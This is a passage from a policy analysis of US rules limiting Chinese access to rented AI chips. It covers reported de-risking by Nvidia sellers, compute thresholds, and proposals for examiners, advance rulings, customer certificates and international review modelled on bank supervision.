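Within days, CNBC reported that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) that they won't supply chips if *any* of the computing power goes to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays the report, which is based on two unnamed people. Nvidia had earlier refused only customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* (Tom's Hardware) gives that limit as 49%.

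The table shows the most H100s that a data centre could rent to one Chinese customer under each limit. Both legal controls apply, so the lower of the two numbers is the maximum.

| H100s in the data centre | 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | November 2026 control | Sellers' reported condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 757 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 757 | 0 |

If the report is right, the sellers are de-risking, because they are refusing to sell to a whole class of data centres instead of finding out how much each one rents to Chinese companies.

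The new rule is the most obvious of several possible causes. It came out during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation in both Singapore and the United States. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that Nvidia was also warning its customers about the Remote Access Security Act. Either the scandal or the Act could have led a seller to refuse Chinese business, even under a much clearer rule.

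Nvidia has also started to require neoclouds to name their customers and say how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, according to a report by The Information relayed in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment. The rule requires sellers to collect something like this, so the demand isn't clearly excessive, but it may not be enough, because a list of names doesn't show who owns the customers. Nvidia also has a commercial use for the list, since it has to decide which neoclouds get scarce chips.

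The third report is the weakest evidence of defensive behaviour. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, citing the Financial Times, says Nvidia has told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia for now. Most shipments to those countries now need a licence whoever the final customer is, so the pause may be ordinary compliance. The pause would look more defensive if it also covered American-owned buyers, who are exempt.

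Sellers are looking for other buyers for some of the chips they refuse to supply to Chinese customers. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, that Asian data centres are seeking American customers, and that the price of renting a B300 has fallen by about 7% in a month, though part of that month came before the rule. If the fall continues, sellers will have fewer other buyers to turn to, and it should become clearer whether they refuse Chinese business out of fear or because refusing costs them little.

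None of these reports gives the number of licence applications or self-disclosures, and all of them are public only through second-hand accounts. They support the prediction about refusals fairly well but barely support the others.

### A threshold that protects firms below it

The November rule is one country's attempt to keep its chips from its rivals. An international agreement might have a different aim, such as stopping anyone from training a very large model without safety tests, but somebody would still have to judge the providers' checks. The agreement could set a fixed threshold and require judgement only for customers above it.

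The sellers' reported behaviour shows that a threshold isn't enough. The rule permits a data centre to rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company. Sellers reportedly permit none, because the rule doesn't specify how to prove that a data centre is below the threshold. British banks did use a higher limit for payments without consent, but a bank can see the size of a payment.

An agreement could therefore list the evidence that suffices below the threshold. For example, the data centre might supply an extract from the company register, the names of all owners with a stake of at least 25%, and an auditor's statement of how much computing power each customer gets. A seller who held these papers and had no reason to doubt them would be safe from penalties. A front company with good papers would sometimes get through, but with 757 H100s it would need over ten years to complete the largest kind of training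 run. The protection should not apply where there are signs of a cyberattack, since an attack may need only a handful of chips.

The number would also need regular revision. An American rule of January 2025, which never came into force in practice, would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The November threshold is less than half of that, and 223 B300s are enough to exceed it. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has the same problem, because inflation brings more ordinary deposits above it every year. With AI there is also a reason to lower the threshold, since better training methods let developers build the same model with less computing power. Because a treaty takes years to amend, its drafters could leave the number to a technical committee.

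### Examiners who know data centres

A specialist examiner could tell providers in advance whether their checks are adequate, which BIS tells them only afterwards. FATF found that better-resourced bank supervisors did better, which is a reason to fund such an examiner properly.

Compute has a big advantage here because there are so few providers. Suppose 60 companies worldwide rent out enough chips to matter, and four examiners spend six weeks at each of them every year. That is 1,440 weeks of work, which would take about 32 people, compared with the 8,000 or more federal examiners who check American banks. An agreement could pay for engineers who understand both clusters and company ownership, and all 32 could meet to compare their verdicts.

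Examiners may also get too close to the providers they check, because there are so few companies that these are their most likely future employers. Moving examiners between providers would help a little.

Examiners should also test providers' checks directly, because files rarely show whether a procedure works. An examiner could set up a company with a hidden owner in a listed country, try to rent 800 chips, and see whether the provider notices. Twenty such attempts a year would give the authorities a measured failure rate for the checks, which bank supervisors almost never have. The attempts would have to be realistic, and the law would have to permit them. Providers would presumably dislike the tests, but a provider that caught 19 out of 20 would have strong evidence that its checks work if an examiner criticized its records as sparse.

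### Answers in advance

A provider could also ask for a binding answer before it takes on a customer. No bank regulator offers quite this for changes to a bank's checks, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came close when its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a way to approve data centres abroad in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS details of their customers and security measures, and that the host country would also have to give assurances. An approved data centre could then get its chips more quickly.

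The scheme lasted about two years. The November rule abolished it, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes, just when many data centres gained a reason to want it. Holland & Knight reports one surviving exception, for certain preapproved companies in the United Arab Emirates.

Another risk is that the authority later changes its position. BIS gave companies an official answer on cloud computing in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, but it now says that some of them were breaking a control all along. An advance ruling is worth little unless it protects what a company did before the change.

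Approved lists are a simpler way to give companies an answer in advance. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* gave chip factories extra procedures for checking their customers, in response to public requests. A factory can now largely rely on whether BIS counts a chip's designer as approved or authorised, which takes minutes to check. The burden falls on designers who aren't on the list. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel, who can't count as authorised and must get individual approval.

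Treating a request as approved if nobody answers by a deadline might be worth the risk for banks, but it probably isn't for the largest training runs, where one mistaken approval could do far more harm than fifteen transfers through a pensioner's account. If the deadline passes, the request could instead go to a more senior official, who would have to explain the delay.

### A remedy for refused customers

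Banking has very little to offer here, since a customer who loses an account often never learns why.

A customer could prove to the examiner once who owns it, and receive a certificate. Any provider could rely on the certificate without fear of a penalty, though no provider would have to. The Canadian start-up with the 4% investor in Shanghai could show it to every data centre instead of arguing its case with each one. This would be more useful than a right to appeal against the provider's decision. An appeal wouldn't help much, because a company can always find a commercial reason not to serve somebody, and a tribunal can hardly order Nvidia's sellers to supply every neocloud.

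Front companies would also apply for certificates, and if the examiner approved one by mistake, every provider would be misled. The examiner could reduce this risk by making certificates expire quickly and requiring customers to report new investors. There are perhaps 2,000 large customers in the world, so the examiner could review every applicant carefully, which is impossible for banks because they have too many customers.

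Some refusals would rest on secret intelligence. An authority may know that a start-up works for a foreign army but be unable to say how it knows. The start-up would then get a refusal without an explanation, and an honest company could get one by mistake. A judge with a security clearance could review the evidence in private, which would be better than no review.

### Reviewing the national supervisors

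If each country supervised its own providers, some would be lenient. FATF has assessors from other countries review each supervisor, but an evaluation round takes about a decade, and assessors seldom criticise a country for being too strict. A review of compute supervision would have to be much faster and assess how often providers refuse customers without good reason, as well as how often they miss offenders.

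Only the United States currently applies pressure. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or blacklist companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia told its data centres to comply within days, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and discussing with the United States "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

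This gets quick results, but unlike in peer review, nobody checks whether the Americans apply their own rule well. They have also exempted American-owned buyers from the licences that Singaporean buyers need, so a Singaporean company may reasonably suspect that the rule protects American cloud companies as well as American security.

China has threatened countermeasures and would be unlikely to help supervise a rule meant to deny it computing power. It might join an agreement with limits that apply to everyone, such as tests before the largest training runs, but reviewers would still need to see customer files. A Chinese reviewer in Virginia could learn which companies work for the Pentagon, and an American reviewer in Shenzhen could learn which ones work for the Chinese military. Providers could remove the names, but then reviewers couldn't check who the customers were.
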